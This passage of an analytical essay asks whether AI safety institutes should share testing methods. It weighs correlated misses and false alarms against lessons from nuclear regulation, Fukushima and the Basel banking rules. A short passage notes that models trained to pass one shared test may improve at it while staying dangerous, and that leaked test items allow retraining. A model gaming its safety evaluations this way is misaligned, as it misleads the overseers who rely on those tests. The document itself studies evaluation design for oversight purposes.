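So far, a danger has counted as found if any one institute raises an alarm. This rule keeps misses low but lets through every institute's false alarms. Suppose three institutes with independent errors each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of safe ones. Under this rule, they would together miss 0.8 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 14 percent of safe ones.

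| Who must raise the alarm | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A single institute, working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If 50 models in every 1,000 were dangerous, the "any one" rule would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 135 safe ones. Requiring two alarms would cut the false alarms to about 7 but miss 5 dangerous models. With ten independent institutes and the "any one" rule, 40 percent of safe models would set off at least one alarm. If all ten used one shared method, only 5 percent would. Developers who face ten different tests therefore have a fair complaint, even if all ten tests are good.

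Requiring a majority has a serious drawback when some dangers are hard to find, because an institute that finds one alone is outvoted. In the earlier example, a single institute has an 8 percent chance of finding a hard danger. At least two of three institutes would find it less than 2 percent of the time, and a majority of a larger group would do so even more rarely. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem in software, where adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable if most programmers get certain inputs wrong.

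Institutes can avoid much of this trade-off by investigating when only one of them raises an alarm. In the Network's 2024 pilot, the disagreement over mathematics scores led three institutes to exchange logs and find the fault. An investigation is a much smaller burden than delaying a safe model, but it only works if institutes can read each other's records.

### Does communication reduce variety?

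Institutes that compare results will also correct their methods, which changes how their errors are related. Take the two institutes that each miss 20 percent of dangers and jointly miss 9.8 percent. Suppose they investigate every disagreement, and each learns to find whatever the other found. Each now misses only 9.8 percent, but they miss exactly the same dangers. Together they still miss 9.8 percent, and they have no disagreements left to learn from. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

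Communication can also discourage institutes from running their own trials. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who can either experiment or wait to learn from their neighbours' successes. The more neighbours people had, the less they experimented, and the group learned less. Their welfare was highest with a moderate number of connections, because people with too few seldom heard about discoveries. A small institute that expects to receive Britain's results has a similar reason to wait.

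*The network structure of exploration and exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) used a computer simulation to study groups working on a complex problem, in which less successful members copied more successful ones. Groups that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone settled on the same fairly good solution before anyone found a better one.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related result in models of scientists choosing between two theories. The scientists share all their data but test only the theory that currently looks better. A few unlucky results can persuade them all to abandon the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Scientists with fewer connections are slower to agree, so somebody is more likely to keep testing the better theory.

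Suppose three institutes each test a new method on five planted dangers. The new method actually finds 60 percent of dangers, while the old one is known to find 50 percent. If each institute decides alone and keeps the new method only if it finds at least three of the five, there is a 3 percent chance that all three drop it. If they pool their results and keep it only if it finds at least eight of the fifteen, that chance rises to 21 percent. Pooling gives each institute better evidence for its decision, but deciding separately makes it more likely that at least one keeps the better method.

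Deciding separately is worse if the new method is bad. If it finds only 40 percent of dangers, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of the three institutes keeps it, compared with 21 percent if they pool their results. More evidence largely removes the reason to decide separately. If each institute had 100 planted dangers and they pooled their results, they would drop the better method less than one time in a thousand.

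*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tests Zollman's result under a wider range of assumptions and finds that it often fails to hold. The paper calls reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities, but finds that groups reliably benefit from trying several options for a while before agreeing. Institutes may therefore be able to keep a variety of methods without communicating less, for example by agreeing to continue trials of a method after the early results disappoint.

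Experiments on people also give mixed results. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation, groups that spread information quickly did better, even though the problem was of a kind that should have favoured slow communication. But *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) found that people in a group tended to settle on similar solutions even when another was just as good.

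The results may conflict because people copy in different ways. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected groups do better when members copy whoever is doing best. An institute that copies a respected leader is closer to copying whoever is doing best, so close contact could be riskier for the Network than Mason and Watts's result suggests.

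The experiments also gave participants quick feedback, which institutes usually lack. In Mason, Jones and Goldstone's study, participants received a score for every guess and could see their neighbours' scores, so a good solution could spread because people saw that it worked. An institute that misses a danger may not find out for years, and until then its method can spread because it is popular or the institute is prestigious. The benefits of fast communication in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to institutes.

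What people communicate about also matters. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), groups of 16 worked on a complex problem that required them to gather facts and propose theories to explain them. In tightly clustered groups, where a person's contacts also knew one another's work through direct contact, members found a wider range of facts but proposed a narrower range of theories. For the institutes, facts are things like logs, bugs and test results, and the nearest thing to a theory is a threat model. Close contact may therefore help them find faults in their tests but make them less likely to think of a danger that nobody has tested for.

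Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that if all scientists run the same tests, they may miss what other tests would show, but also that mechanisms that preserve variety can delay agreement on a correct theory. Similarly, if one institute finds a much better way to detect a dangerous ability, the others may pass models they should have flagged while they keep using their old methods.

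## What did nuclear regulators gain and miss by working together?

AI safety institutes have shared methods for about two years, too short a time to learn what they have missed. Nuclear regulators have shared standards and reviewed one another's work for decades, and the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant exposed many problems they had failed to catch or correct. Most of these came from Japan's failure to act on warnings and adopt better practices from abroad, but regulators in many other countries had also overlooked some of the dangers.

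### Institutions that followed accidents

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant operators to inspect its members' plants. According to the nuclear blogger Devanney, the companies had a financial motive, because a US liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect made them one another's insurers. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a company that refused to join would find it nearly impossible to insure its plants.

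After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world formed a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its teams, drawn from outside a plant's organisation, compare the plant with "standards of excellence" but do not evaluate its design, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Each member country reports on its own safety measures and answers other members' questions at regular meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards and sends teams to review national regulators at their governments' request.

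*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the best-known study of whether such reviews work, is about INPO. It draws on well over a hundred interviews and describes American safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The companies were "hostages" because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Interviews can explain why managers changed their procedures, but they cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and INPO inspected every American plant, so there was no comparison group.

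### The 2007 review of Japan

The IAEA's review of Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), shows how a review works and how little it can achieve. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), NISA first used a questionnaire to assess itself against the IAEA's standards. In February 2007 a small team went to Tokyo to check the self-assessment and choose issues for discussion. In June, ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days interviewing officials, reading documents and watching an inspection at a nuclear plant. They sorted their findings into good practices, recommendations and milder suggestions.

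Japan asked for the review and set its scope. The IAEA calls such a review "neither an inspection nor an audit". It accepts that countries organise regulation differently, but wants their approaches to become more alike. Its reviewers depend on the host for most of their evidence and cannot make the host act on their advice.

The reviewers noticed several of the weaknesses that mattered in 2011. Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than its plants were designed to withstand, because officials thought that preventive measures made the plants safe enough. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily, and the reviewers only suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach. They also found that events at foreign plants had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan, and that NISA could not see the information that Japanese companies received from WANO and INPO. They responded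 more firmly to these problems, recommending that NISA make sure companies learned from accidents and faults abroad.

In other areas the reviewers were too reassuring. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the reviewers judged it "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) later claimed that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice on independence in 2007 as it did after the accident, which greatly overstates the earlier advice. The reviewers also concluded that "all important safety elements" received regular attention through the safety reviews that companies carried out every ten years. These reviews followed an international practice but left out an essential part of it. They did not require companies to reassess the danger from earthquakes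 and floods, according to the IAEA's own report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

Japan made little use of the advice it did get. The IAEA found in 2015 that the reviewers' suggestions about severe accidents had led to no further efforts. The government had not asked for the usual follow-up review, according to AESJ, Japan's society of nuclear scientists and engineers. A new regulator replaced NISA in September 2012. An IAEA team that visited in January 2016 found it independent and open but short of technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). The team also called for stronger inspections. A Japanese regulator who assisted the team said that the 2007 reviewers had raised the same problem and Japan had never acted, according to phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

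### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity. The emergency generators started as planned, but a tsunami then flooded most of them, along with electrical equipment in the basements and the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling. The fuel in three of the six reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several layers of protection at once.

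One emergency generator survived at Unit 6. It was cooled by air, so it did not need the seawater pumps. It powered cooling for Units 5 and 6, which had been shut down before the earthquake and were easier to keep safe.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had badly underestimated the height of a possible tsunami. The original design allowed for 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile's 1960 earthquake had reached at a nearby port. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, developed by consensus, and TEPCO and other Japanese companies adopted it. The method's standard model assumed that no earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami, so every calculation made with the method contained that assumption. TEPCO's 2009 estimate was 6.1 metres, and the company raised some pump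 motors in response.

TEPCO also tried another model between 2007 and 2009. It assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, as a government research body had proposed, and got a wave of about 15 metres, close to the height of the actual tsunami. TEPCO and NISA decided the matter needed more study, and the power companies asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the tsunami models. The society was still working on this in March 2011. In the meantime, TEPCO took no precautions against the higher estimate, and NISA did not demand any.

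This was a monoculture inside one country. A different model found the danger, but this didn't help because nobody was required to act on the disagreement. The companies referred the disagreement back to the body that had written the standard method.

Evidence from abroad also suggested that the Fukushima plant was at risk of flooding. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s, in geological settings similar to Japan's. Floods had hit the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999 and seawater pumps at a plant in Madras in 2004. PreventionWeb's *Why Fukushima was preventable*, a summary of a paper by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, reports that European countries significantly strengthened their plants' defences after the French flood and that the United States took similar action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper itself, published by the Carnegie Endowment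 (2012), argues that the Fukushima plant would have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO had updated its design. Acton said at an event in Beijing that the international guidelines were sound and that the problem was the failure to apply them, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear safety after Fukushima* (2012).

Japan's parliament set up an inquiry to find out why. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that TEPCO's relationship with NISA amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In other words, the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. The inquiry called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. That helps explain why a warning of a 15-metre wave led only to more study. But the inquiry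 covered only Japan, so it cannot establish whether other countries had the same weaknesses.

### What other countries had also missed

Some of TEPCO's mistakes were common. Its estimates of accident risk considered one reactor at a time, as was normal in the IAEA's member countries. Its accident plans assumed that mains power would soon return and that batteries would always be available. They also did not allow for several reactors failing at once, or for an earthquake that kept outside help from reaching the site. The IAEA describes this approach as typical of international practice at the time.

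Regulators had little reason from experience to consider accidents at several reactors at once. Fukushima was the only accident of its kind in the history of nuclear power, according to Burns, a former general counsel of the US nuclear regulator, so decades of shared records from other plants could not have contained an example. But anyone who imagined a large flood at a site with six reactors could have foreseen the problem.

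WANO's reforms are further evidence of a shared gap. In October 2011 its members voted unanimously for a wider programme, according to WANO (2015). Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists the additions, which include emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and some aspects of plant design. WANO's reviews of plants around the world had not covered these subjects. WANO said it now recognised that "an accident in the future is possible, however remote", according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. National regulators covered some of these subjects, so the gap in WANO's reviews did not leave every country unprotected.

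The EU's stress tests of 2011 and 2012 provided a much better comparison. Operators in 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine assessed how their plants would cope with extreme natural events, loss of power and cooling, and severe accidents. National regulators checked the results, and more than 70 experts from 24 countries then reviewed the regulators' reports. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012), each expert could read every report, and together they asked over 2,000 questions. They met for two weeks in Luxembourg, then teams of eight visited each country.

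They found that countries assessed natural hazards very differently, and that some sites had not shown they had enough staff and equipment to deal with several reactors at once. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) adds that four reactors had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Only four countries had fully independent safety systems in well-protected places, and only seven already had mobile equipment such as diesel generators. Japan was therefore not alone in assuming that power would soon return. In many cases, plants had still not carried out measures that countries agreed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. National regulators nevertheless saw no technical reason to close any plant. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

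The designers of the stress tests chose the topics from the first lessons of Fukushima, so the tests were best suited to finding the weaknesses that accident had exposed. The campaign group Greenpeace objected in its *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) that the tests excluded unlikely accidents without sufficient justification. Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the objection is reasonable, since Japanese officials had also dismissed dangers as too unlikely. Other campaigners pointed out that the tests ignored emergency plans for people living near the plants. The Commission then launched a study of those plans and noted that 47 EU plants had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

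### Monoculture or failure to learn?

The accident involved both a failure to learn and a lack of plans for several failing reactors, but the failure to learn contributed more. If TEPCO had acted on its own calculation or protected its generators as some foreign operators did, the plant might have survived without needing those plans.

Some thirty years of meetings between regulators also failed to spread one safety practice to the United States and Japan, two of the largest nuclear countries. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactive material from gas released to relieve pressure in a damaged reactor, but American and Japanese regulators did not, according to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*. Unfiltered gas from Fukushima contaminated land where about 100,000 people had lived. American officials later put the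 cost of filters at $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

| Weakness at Fukushima | Situation before the accident | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami estimate too low | Japanese companies shared one method, and a different model gave about the right height | National monoculture, and failure to act on a warning |
| Regulator too close to industry | International standards required independence | Failure to apply a standard |
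| No filters on vents | European regulators required them, American and Japanese ones did not | Failure to adopt better foreign practice |
| No plan for a long loss of power | Some countries had prepared, but many plants still had weak protection | Partly a shared gap |
| No plan for several reactors failing at once | Typical of international practice | Shared blind spot |

The IAEA's standards already required operators to reassess natural hazards periodically, and a review after the accident led to only a few amendments. This supports Acton's view that the standards were not the main problem, although the review came from the IAEA's own standards commission.

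Cooperation helped countries correct the shared gaps once they knew about them. By 2014, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety were reporting extra equipment for long power losses and new assessments of accidents at several reactors. These are the countries' own reports, but they indicate that a lesson from one accident reached many regulators within three years.

### What carries over to AI testing

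AI safety institutes, like Japan's nuclear regulators, could endorse common guidance without following it. Reviewers who visit by invitation may also be too polite to insist on changes. If institutes reviewed one another's methods, a published reply to each recommendation would at least show which advice an institute had rejected.

The tsunami calculation shows why having two methods is not enough. Suppose one institute's test finds that a model can help with a dangerous attack and the standard test does not. If everyone waits for the standard test's developers to resolve the disagreement, the model may be on sale long before they do. Institutes would need to agree beforehand who investigates and what precautions apply in the meantime. Most institutes could only ask for such precautions, whereas nuclear regulators can usually order a plant to shut down.

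The Network's guidance leaves out agents and attacks on safeguards, just as WANO left out severe accidents. Both bodies had practical reasons to start with a narrower task, but members risk treating the common programme as a complete list of dangers. In Europe, campaigners raised emergency planning when the official tests had left it out, which suggests that it helps to ask outsiders what is missing.

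Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Reactors change slowly. When the IAEA's team visited Japan in 2007, 12 of the country's reactors were more than 30 years old, so a review every ten years could still examine much the same machine. WANO now reviews each plant every four years, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in one year. Nuclear engineers also have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, which they can use to estimate the chance of some accidents. AI evaluators have no comparable data for most of the dangers they test for.

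Nuclear regulators also mostly oversee different plants, with different designs and sites. The stress-test reviewers warned that a safety feature that works well at one plant may not suit another. A flood that one regulator failed to anticipate damages only the plants in its path. AI safety institutes, however, often test the same model, which people may then use in all ten jurisdictions at once. A danger that every institute missed could therefore appear everywhere on the day of release, before any institute could learn from an accident abroad.

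## Did common capital rules make banks fail together?

Shared mistakes can do damage much faster in banking than in nuclear power. In just over a year from August 2007, governments rescued large banks in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, many of which owned the same kinds of American mortgage securities. Most of these banks followed capital rules that came from one international committee. The rules gave them a reason to buy the securities, but probably not the main one. Insurers and investment funds that the rules did not cover also bought the securities, and some countries with the same rules came through the crisis fairly well.

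### How a voluntary rulebook spread

In June 1974 the West German bank Herstatt collapsed, and foreign banks lost payments it owed them. Later that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee's accords have no legal force until governments write them into national rules. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking* contrasts the Committee's work with trade and foreign investment, where countries rely mainly on binding international law.

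Under the first accord, of July 1988, international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, adjusted for risk. Capital is funding that comes mainly from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. About a dozen countries wrote the accord, but more than 100 eventually adopted some version of it.

Competition and pressure both helped the common capital standard spread. In the 1980s American and British regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, but feared losing business to Japanese banks that held less. In 1987 they announced a joint standard, which they could have imposed on foreign banks in New York and London, and other governments soon agreed to a common one. Countries outside the Basel Committee had reasons to follow, because investors used the standard's 8 percent minimum to judge foreign banks, and the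 International Monetary Fund and World Bank later assessed countries' bank supervision against the Committee's principles. *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis* (Turk, 2014) explains international financial rules by the interests of states, not by networks of regulators.

The accord is some evidence against the prediction that AI safety institutes will agree on steps but not on numbers. In the environmental study, contact between officials did not bring policy settings closer together, but under the accord an exact number spread around the world without a treaty. This was probably because investors and foreign regulators rewarded banks for meeting it. If insurers or large customers began to ask for a particular number of runs in AI tests, that number could spread in the same way.

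### From a loan to a capital requirement

The accord adjusted for risk by giving each kind of asset a risk weight. A bank multiplied the asset's value by its weight and needed capital equal to 8 percent of the result. A loan to a company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank that lent companies $100 million needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages had a weight of 50 percent, so a bank needed only $4 million for $100 million of them.

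In 2001 American regulators set a risk weight of 20 percent for securities with the two highest credit ratings. A bank could now sell its mortgages to a firm that packaged them into securities, then buy back the highly rated ones, which required $1.6 million of capital per $100 million held. With $8 million of capital, a bank could own $100 million of company loans, $200 million of mortgages or $500 million of highly rated mortgage securities. If the ratings were wrong, every bank that had chosen the securities would be short of capital at the same time.

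For its second accord, Basel II, the Basel Committee proposed a choice between two methods. A bank could use standard weights that depended on outside credit ratings, or it could use its own rating system if its supervisor approved. The first method made banks around the world rely on the same few rating agencies. Banks using the second tended to build their models in similar ways, so it offered less variety than it seemed to.

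### Value-at-risk and forced selling

Banks usually modeled the risk of traded assets with value-at-risk, a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a portfolio's one-day value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is $1 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred. Since 1996, the Committee had let banks use such models to calculate capital for their trading, and Basel II extended similar methods to loans.

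In May 2001 seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, sent the Committee a severe criticism of its plans, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They pointed out that value-at-risk does not measure how bad the worst days are. A portfolio with a value-at-risk of $1 million might lose at most $1.1 million, or it might lose $100 million.

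Value-at-risk can also make a safer portfolio look riskier. Suppose a loan has a 0.7 percent chance of losing $100. Its value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent. With two such loans that default independently, the chance of at least one loss is 1.4 percent, so the pair's value-at-risk is $100, even though the separate figures for the two loans add up to zero.

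Their main objection was that banks change the risks they are trying to measure. A bank that expects prices to swing may sell, and its sale moves the price. This matters little in calm times, when some traders sell while others buy, but in a crisis traders with similar models may all want to sell.

A simplified example shows how a small fall in prices can force a bank to sell. Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital and must keep its value-at-risk no higher than that. Its model estimates the loss on a bad day at 5 percent, so it can hold $100 million of securities. Prices then fall by 1 percent. The bank loses $1 million, and its remaining $4 million of capital supports only $80 million of securities. It still holds $99 million, so it must sell $19 million. If the fall also raises the model's estimate of a bad day's loss to 6 percent, the limit drops to about $67 million and the bank must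 sell about $32 million.

One bank might find buyers for that amount, but ten banks with the same model would offer about $320 million of the same securities at once. The price would fall further, and the banks' limits would shrink again. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* calls this a fallacy of composition, because prudent behaviour by each institution can make a crisis worse for all of them.

Daníelsson and colleagues gave two historical examples. Before the stock market crash of 1987, many investors had bought protection that relied on selling futures contracts as prices fell, and the market stopped working properly when they all tried to sell. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as banks and hedge funds abandoned the same bet on a rising dollar. They also cited simulations in which value-at-risk rules made prices fall further and take longer to recover. The rules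 stopped bolder investors from buying when cautious ones had to sell, and in some cases the market collapsed when it would not have done so without the rules.

The simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but the historical examples are weak evidence against common rules. The crash of 1987 came before the first Basel accord, and no regulator told traders to bet against the yen. People in the same market can copy one another's strategies even without common rules.

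Running an AI safety institute's test does not make a model more dangerous, but the test can influence models if developers train them to pass it. When every institute uses the same test, every developer has the same target, and models may improve at the test while remaining just as dangerous in other ways.

### The case for different banks and different rules

After the crisis, the central banker Haldane and the ecologist May compared banks to species in a food web. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), they argued that banks had become too alike as each tried to spread its own risks. The banks relied on the same kinds of short-term borrowing, bought the same complicated securities and managed the risks with "the same value-at-risk models".

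They distinguished two ways one bank's failure can hurt others. If the failed bank can't repay its loans from other banks, those banks share the loss, so each loses less. But if the failure leads to a rushed sale of securities, the price falls for every bank that owns them. This second kind of shock grows as more banks fail, and it is the kind that similarity between banks makes worse.

Haldane and May also offered a simple model of *N* banks and *N* unrelated kinds of asset. Each asset has a small chance, ε, of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε and all fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank spreads its money equally over all the assets, each fails with probability (*N*ε)ᴺ/*N*!, and all fail together with the same probability because they hold the same assets in the same proportions.

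In an example with three banks that hold separate assets, each bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, and all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If the banks spread their risk by holding identical portfolios, each bank's chance of failing drops to 0.45 percent, which makes it about 22 times safer. But when one bank fails, they all do, so the chance of a total collapse is also 0.45 percent, four and a half times what it was with separate assets.

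The model does not show which arrangement is better. With separate assets, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one bank fails. If two failures cost twice as much as one, a collapse of all three would have to cost about 85 times as much as a single failure for separate portfolios to be better. If each bank had a 1 percent chance of failing instead of 10 percent, it would have to cost about 8,600 times as much. The argument for variety therefore depends heavily on forced sales and other links between banks, which this model leaves out.

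The case for diversity is stronger for AI safety institutes than for banks. A bank's failure hurts its creditors even if other banks survive, but a danger that one institute misses does much less harm if another reports it in time. Shared misses matter most, so institutes give up less than banks do by differing from one another.

The American legal scholar Roberta Romano said in a lecture that the convergence of rules under the Basel accords might have helped fuel the crisis, according to *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), by the Global Network for Advanced Management. Low risk weights drew banks in many countries towards mortgages and mortgage securities. A bad weight in an international accord can distort dozens of banking systems instead of just one country's.

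Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes keeping the accords but letting a country ask to depart from them. Other regulators would review the country's plan, then watch its effects and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the world's banks. Regulators would learn which rules work, and banks would be less likely to follow the same mistaken strategy everywhere.

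Romano argues that regulators cannot reliably predict which rules or financial products will cause a crisis, but the proposal would require reviewers to judge exactly that. The reviewers would probably also share the beliefs behind the common rule. Suppose a country had asked in 2004 to triple the capital its banks must hold against top-rated mortgage securities. Reviewers would have seen higher costs for those banks and, for the next three years, no benefit.

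### The defence of common rules

Basel II can't have done much direct damage in the United States, because it was barely in force there. The Committee published the accord in 2004, but the American version took effect only in April 2008, and the largest banks then had to run it alongside the old rules for a trial period. EU countries introduced it in 2007 and 2008. Most banks bought their mortgage securities under rules derived from the 1988 accord.

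This defence is weaker for value-at-risk, which trading banks had already used for a decade under the earlier rules. It also leaves out the big American investment banks, whose regulator had let them use Basel II methods to calculate their capital since 2004. One of them, Bear Stearns, had more capital than those methods required when it ran out of cash in March 2008.

National choices also mattered. The 20 percent weight for highly rated securities was an American rule, although it resembled what the Committee was planning. Canada limited its banks' total assets to about 20 times their capital, and none of its large banks failed. Canadian mortgages were also safer than American ones, so the limit doesn't fully explain the banks' survival. Spain made banks hold capital against the separate companies that many foreign banks used to keep securities off their books. Spanish banks largely avoided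 that business, which spared them one crisis. But the rule didn't protect them from a property crash at home, and many savings banks failed a few years later.

Banks can also be alike in ways that capital rules barely affect. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives the example of banks that all rely on short-term borrowing from investors, as the British mortgage lender Northern Rock did. In June 2007 its regulator approved its use of Basel II models, which lowered its capital requirement, and in July it raised its dividend. In September, investors would no longer lend to it and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock's reliance on short-term borrowing caused the run, although the new rules had let it pay out money it would soon need.

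The last defence of common rules is that without them, countries may compete to have the weakest rules. A government that demands more capital than its neighbours protects its taxpayers, but its banks lose customers to foreign rivals and will complain loudly. American and British regulators sought a common standard in the 1980s partly for this reason. A common minimum limits how far countries can lower their requirements but leaves them free to demand more, as Canada did.

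On this evidence, common rules made the crisis worse, but it could have happened without them. In *Faulty Basel*, Levinson (2010) makes the more modest and easier to defend claim that decades of international banking agreements did little to protect the world from the collapse of the American subprime mortgage market.

### One rulebook, 32 measurements

Banks that follow the same rules may still measure the same risk differently. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compares how 32 large international banks assessed the same government, corporate and bank borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely each was to default and how much a lender would lose if it did.

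The Committee calculated that a bank whose capital was 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets could have reported anything from 8 percent, with the strictest banks' methods, to 12 percent, with the most lenient banks' methods. Most banks were closer together than that. They agreed most about companies and least about governments, which default so rarely that the banks had few past losses to learn from.

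A separate part of the study covered more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what they owned. The rest came from differences in practice among banks and their supervisors, even though all of them worked within one international framework.

These results do not rule out a monoculture. If 32 banks rank borrowers in nearly the same order, they may all rank the same dangerous borrower as one of the safest. Differences in their estimates of how risky each borrower is would not expose the mistake, because every bank would still rate that borrower as safer than most. Some of those differences may also have been self-serving, since a bank that estimates a lower risk needs less capital. Ten AI safety institutes could similarly report different scores for every model and still all wrongly rank the same one as the safest.

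### Measures that fail in different ways

After the crisis the Committee added a much cruder measure, the leverage ratio, as part of the Basel III accord of 2010. It requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total assets and similar commitments, whatever their risk. The table compares it with the 8 percent rule for three banks with $1 billion of assets each, using Basel II's standard weights and ignoring differences in what counts as capital.

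| What the bank owns | Risk weight | Capital under the 8 percent rule | Capital under the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of top-rated governments | 0% | $0 | $30 million |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | $16 million | $30 million |
| Loans to unrated companies | 100% | $80 million | $30 million |

The leverage ratio would be a poor rule by itself, because a bank could swap its government bonds for risky loans without needing any more capital. It is useful as a second check because a bad risk weight for mortgage securities does not affect it. The second bank would therefore need almost twice as much capital as under the 8 percent rule. For the third bank, the 8 percent rule is the stricter of the two, so it determines how much capital the bank needs. Each measure is fairly strong where the other is weak, and pairings of this kind also work best in software testing.

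However, the United States already had a leverage ratio before the crisis. It did not cover the investment banks, and it left out many of the securities that commercial banks had moved to separate companies, so this second measure could not reflect the risks in either.

In 2017 the Committee agreed on another limit, the output floor, for banks that use their own models. Such a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give $100 million and the bank's model gives $50 million, the bank must use $72.5 million, which raises its capital requirement, at 8 percent, from $4 million to $5.8 million. The floor protects against models that underestimate risk, but it also ties these banks more closely to the standard weights. If a standard weight is too low, the floor will be too low.

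In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession and estimate how much capital each bank would have left. According to the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019), the US central bank uses its own models as an independent check on the banks' risk management. The banks supply detailed data about their loans, but the Fed relies as little as it can on their estimates. Using one set of models makes the banks' results comparable, but it also applies any error in those models to every bank.

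This makes it risky to publish the models. In a notice on disclosure, the Federal Reserve (2019) warned that banks might copy them instead of developing their own ways to find risks, creating a "model monoculture" in which banks overlooked risks specific to them. Banks might also buy whatever assets the models treated leniently, so that one shock would hit them all. One response to the Fed's plans noted that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies, had published its stress-test model in full. A historical study concluded that this made the test ineffective.

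In 2019 the Fed compromised by publishing important equations, the main variables, and loss rates for hypothetical loan portfolios, but not the complete models. Outsiders could then criticise the method without having all they needed to predict the result. An AI safety institute faces a similar choice in deciding whether to publish its test items, though a developer can retrain a model on leaked questions faster than a bank can replace its loans.

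### Rules and stress tests in 2026

In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish comprehensive documentation of its stress-test models every year. Its board approved the final reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments on its models and scenarios every year, and average each bank's results over two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes are meant to improve transparency and accountability and to make capital requirements less volatile. Publishing the models will let more people find mistakes in them, but will also make the models easier for banks to copy.

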